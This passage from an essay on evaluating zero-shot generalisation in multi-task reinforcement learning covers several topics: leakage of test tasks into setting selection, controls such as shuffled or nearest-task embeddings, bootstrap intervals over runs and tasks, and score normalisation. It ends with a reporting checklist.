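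Choosing settings by their test scores has the same effect. In *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a Decision Transformer the task's parameters, such as the goal velocity, plus a "learned prompt", a set of extra input vectors shared by all tasks. They tried three prompt lengths on three groups of held-out tasks. For each group, their main result uses the length that scored best on those same tasks, and their task split has no separate validation set for choosing it. For a robot arm pushing objects, the best length was 30, and the learned prompt appeared to add 17.5 points. With a length of 15, which was best for the other two groups, the learned prompt would have lowered the score by 2.3 points.

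A third set of tasks, used only to choose checkpoints and settings, keeps the test tasks out of those choices. These *validation tasks* should differ from the training tasks in the same way as the test tasks do. If the test measures extrapolation, validation tasks from inside the training range may favour the wrong settings.

A pretrained encoder can bring in knowledge of the test tasks that the policy didn't learn from its training tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues, for example, used DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on other images, in their experiments with camera images. Such an encoder may have trained on images of mugs even if the policy's training tasks included none. The result can still support a claim about the whole system, but it doesn't show that multi-task training taught the policy to handle new objects. One check is to swap in an encoder trained only on the training tasks.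 If the score falls much further on held-out tasks than on training tasks, the pretraining probably supplied much of the generalisation. Another check is to test with invented names and newly designed objects. The paper should name the encoder and its training data, and specify whether the test objects are new to the encoder or only to the policy.

### Zero-shot with expert data

*DaCe-DT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot generalisation to unseen tasks. Its policy is a Decision Transformer. At every step, the method retrieves the segment most similar to the policy's recent experience from an index of recordings and adds it to the policy's input. For a training task, the index contains segments of the task's 20 highest-return recordings. For the unseen tasks, Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune the policy, but they built the index from "a small set of expert segments".

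Their description does not make clear which tasks these segments came from. They more likely came from the new tasks, because the method keeps a separate index for each task and earlier methods of this kind take demonstrations from the test task. If so, the test is few-shot, as Xu and colleagues call their own use of demonstrations. Even if the segments came only from old tasks, the policy would still receive information about the rewards it had earned so far in the new task, so the test would be zero-shot only in the looser sense that allows memory.

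Song and colleagues compare giving an agent demonstrations of the test task to showing a student the solutions during an exam. In their five main groups of tasks, though, the goal parameters alone worked slightly or clearly better than expert demonstrations. But when one policy had to learn ten different manipulation skills, demonstrations did better, by 63.1 to 57.9, so in that case they supplied something the parameters did not.

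One way to test the label "zero-shot" is to check whether every input could have existed before anyone acted in the new task. Decision Transformers often fail this test because they need a target return. Song and colleagues note that the usual choice, the highest return on the test task, requires prior knowledge of that task. Setting the target to a limit calculated from the reward formula would avoid this problem. If a method uses demonstrations, the paper should give their number, length, quality and source.

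### Tasks that a policy can do without its embedding

In Cheetah-vel, a simulated half-cheetah has to run at a target speed between 0 and 3 m/s. A policy that always runs at 1.5 m/s is off by 0.75 m/s on average, while one that stands still is off by 1.5 m/s on average. If the penalty is proportional to the error, the policy that always runs at 1.5 m/s therefore scores halfway between standing still and perfect, even though it ignores the target.

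Song and colleagues' results come close to this. They trained one Decision Transformer without a task descriptor and another with the goal as an input. The table gives both models' scores on held-out tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Task family | No descriptor | Goal as input |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-vel | 48.7 | 92.3 |
| Ant-dir | 37.6 | 90.0 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 63.4 | 98.3 |
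| Robot arm, pick and place | 51.6 | 92.6 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 113.4 | 142.4 |

On pushing, the policy without a descriptor outscored the expert, so a score of 113 there would be no evidence that a policy had used its task embedding. (The policy was not completely uninformed, since its input reflected the rewards it had earned so far.)

The *average-policy check* requires training one extra policy on all the training tasks with the descriptor removed. If the full policy hardly beats this one on the held-out tasks, those tasks don't test whether the full policy can use a new embedding.

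The *shuffle check* repeats the test after giving each held-out task the embedding of another, and it needs no training. If the score barely changes, either the policy ignores the embedding or the tasks require similar behaviour. The swapped tasks should be far apart, because swapping the embeddings for target speeds of 2.0 and 2.1 m/s would change little even for a perfect policy. A large drop shows that the policy uses the embedding, but not that it generalises, because the score would also drop for a policy that copies its behaviour from the nearest training task.

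The third check therefore runs the policy on each held-out task with the embedding of the nearest training task, chosen from the descriptors and not by trial runs. If the held-out task's own embedding does no better, the result is evidence that the policy is reusing a learned behaviour rather than producing a new one. CompoSuite ran versions of the last two checks in its tests with wrong labels and similar training tasks. A paper should report all three scores next to the main result.

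### Tasks, training runs and episodes

A zero-shot score would change with a different sample of held-out tasks, another training seed, or more test episodes. Collecting more data on one of these sources of variation does little to reduce the variation from the others.

Suppose five training runs of a policy are each tested on the same ten held-out tasks, with 100 episodes per task. Averaged over the runs, the success rates on the ten tasks are

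90, 90, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 60, 40 and 20%

with a mean of 70%. Averaged over the tasks, the five runs score 64, 67, 70, 73 and 76%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each run is better or worse than average by the same amount on every task.

A *bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty in the mean by drawing new samples from the observed results, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculating the mean each time. The middle 95% of these means form the 95% interval. Here the spread between tasks contributes a standard error of 7.1 points and the spread between runs contributes 1.9 points, which gives a combined standard error of √(7.1² + 1.9²), or about 7.4 points. The approximate intervals in the table extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

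| What the bootstrap redraws | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Runs, separately for each task | 68.8 to 71.2% |
| Whole runs | 66.3 to 73.7% |
| Whole runs and tasks | 55.6 to 84.4% |

The first row is the *stratified bootstrap* that Agarwal and colleagues propose. It suits benchmarks where a separate agent trains on each task. In multi-task training, one run produces the scores on all ten tasks, and a poor run may be poor on all of them. Redrawing runs separately for each task lets good and bad runs cancel out, so the interval is too narrow. The second row avoids this and measures how well the training method does on these ten tasks. A claim about new tasks of the same kind needs both the third row and tasks drawn at random rather than picked by hand.

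Running ten times as many episodes would reduce the standard error due to chance within episodes from about 0.6 to 0.2 points, but would barely change the third interval. Doubling the number of runs would narrow that interval from ±14.4 points to ±14.2. Doubling the number of tasks would narrow it to ±10.5 if the spread stayed the same.

In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note that switching a real robot to a new task usually takes more effort than repeating the same one, because someone has to rearrange the scene. They also observe that a policy that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange. Ten tasks this similar provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. The paper's method uses these similarities to choose the most informative trials.

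Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when there are few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found them too narrow with three runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a ten-run example in which four of the intervals compared, some of them from other methods, missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals.

Recent papers use far fewer seeds. Obando-Ceron and colleagues averaged over five seeds and gave 95% intervals across tasks and runs, which is better than most papers do. But their agent's lead on 17 of 28 held-out tasks is weak evidence by itself, because a fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 28 tosses about 17% of the time.

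Wang and colleagues used three seeds, each with a different set of tasks, so the reported spread for their smaller benchmarks mixes variation between training runs with variation between task sets. Their three-seed averages on training tasks, 93.33% for 30 tasks and 88.40% for 50, are identical to the results they list for one of the seeds, so these averages may come from a single run.

With so few runs, a paper can list the result of each one. This matters most when the results vary as widely as they do for the quadcopter policy RepMT-SAC.

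### Averages and scales

In the example with ten tasks, suppose the two hardest test extrapolation and the other eight test interpolation. The policy then succeeds 80% of the time on interpolation and 30% on extrapolation. The overall mean of 70% matches neither rate, and adding more interpolation tasks would raise it even if the policy stayed the same.

The *interquartile mean*, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, makes this problem worse. It pools the scores from all tasks and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. In the example it is about 76%, because the lowest quarter includes every score from the two extrapolation tasks.

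A few extreme scores cannot dominate an interquartile mean. Wang and colleagues compared DaCe-DT with Prompt-DT on eight mazes and reported averages of 36.9 and 18.2. Two mazes supply more than two thirds of DaCe-DT's total. DaCe-DT's lead is smaller when measured by the interquartile means of the eight scores, which are 23.3 and 14.1, and it did worse than Prompt-DT on two of the mazes. The interquartile mean is therefore a good summary within one kind of test, alongside the individual task scores, but a poor one across different kinds of test.

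Returns from different rewards also need a common scale. The next table shows the returns that Wang and colleagues list for their unseen tasks.

| Method | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-DT | 935.3 | −127.7 | 278.7 | 362.1 |
| HarmoDT | 958.5 | −66.5 | 298.3 | 396.8 |
| DaCe-DT | 966.9 | −22.0 | 355.9 | 433.6 |

DaCe-DT's reported improvement over HarmoDT is 9.27%, based on the last column. About three quarters of DaCe-DT's total comes from Cheetah-dir, where it leads by less than 1% and where both test tasks are also training tasks under the split used. Without Cheetah-dir, the improvement would be 44%. Including the training tasks made the gain look smaller in this case, but neither percentage means much, because the totals behind them add rewards for speed to penalties for missing a target speed.

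A reader who saw only the table would also underestimate Prompt-DT, the older method. Xu and colleagues originally reported −37.9 on Cheetah-vel and 367.1 on Ant-dir with five-step prompts. Both results are much better than the table's figures, and the Ant-dir result is also better than DaCe-DT's. Different training data may explain the gap.

Song and colleagues use the standard correction, which they apply before averaging:

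normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A normalised score depends on the expert used to set the scale. The scores above 100 on pushing show that the expert for that task was far from the best possible. And if random behaviour earns 95 and the expert 100, a one-point difference in return becomes 20 points after normalisation. Papers should therefore publish the random and expert returns for each task, so that readers can undo the scaling. Relative improvements can mislead even after normalisation. Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe zero-shot scores of 0.13 and 0.09 as a 50% advantage, but the difference is only 0.04 and both scores are low.

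### What to report

| Item | What a report of a zero-shot test should state |
|---|---|
| Test-time information | Every input the policy receives about the new task, including demonstrations, rewards and target returns |
| Task split | All training, validation and test configurations, and each test task's distance from the nearest training task |
| Kind of test | Interpolation, unseen combination or extrapolation for each task, with separate scores |
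| Selection | Which tasks decided the checkpoint and settings |
| Pretrained parts | Each encoder, its training data, and whether the test objects or words are new to it |
| Controls | Scores with shuffled embeddings, without a descriptor and with the nearest training task's embedding |
| Reference points | Random, expert and from-scratch returns for each task |
| Sample sizes | Numbers of tasks, training runs and episodes, each given separately |
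| Uncertainty | An interval, what the bootstrap redrew, and the result of every run |
| Scores | Returns or success rates for each task, before and after normalisation |
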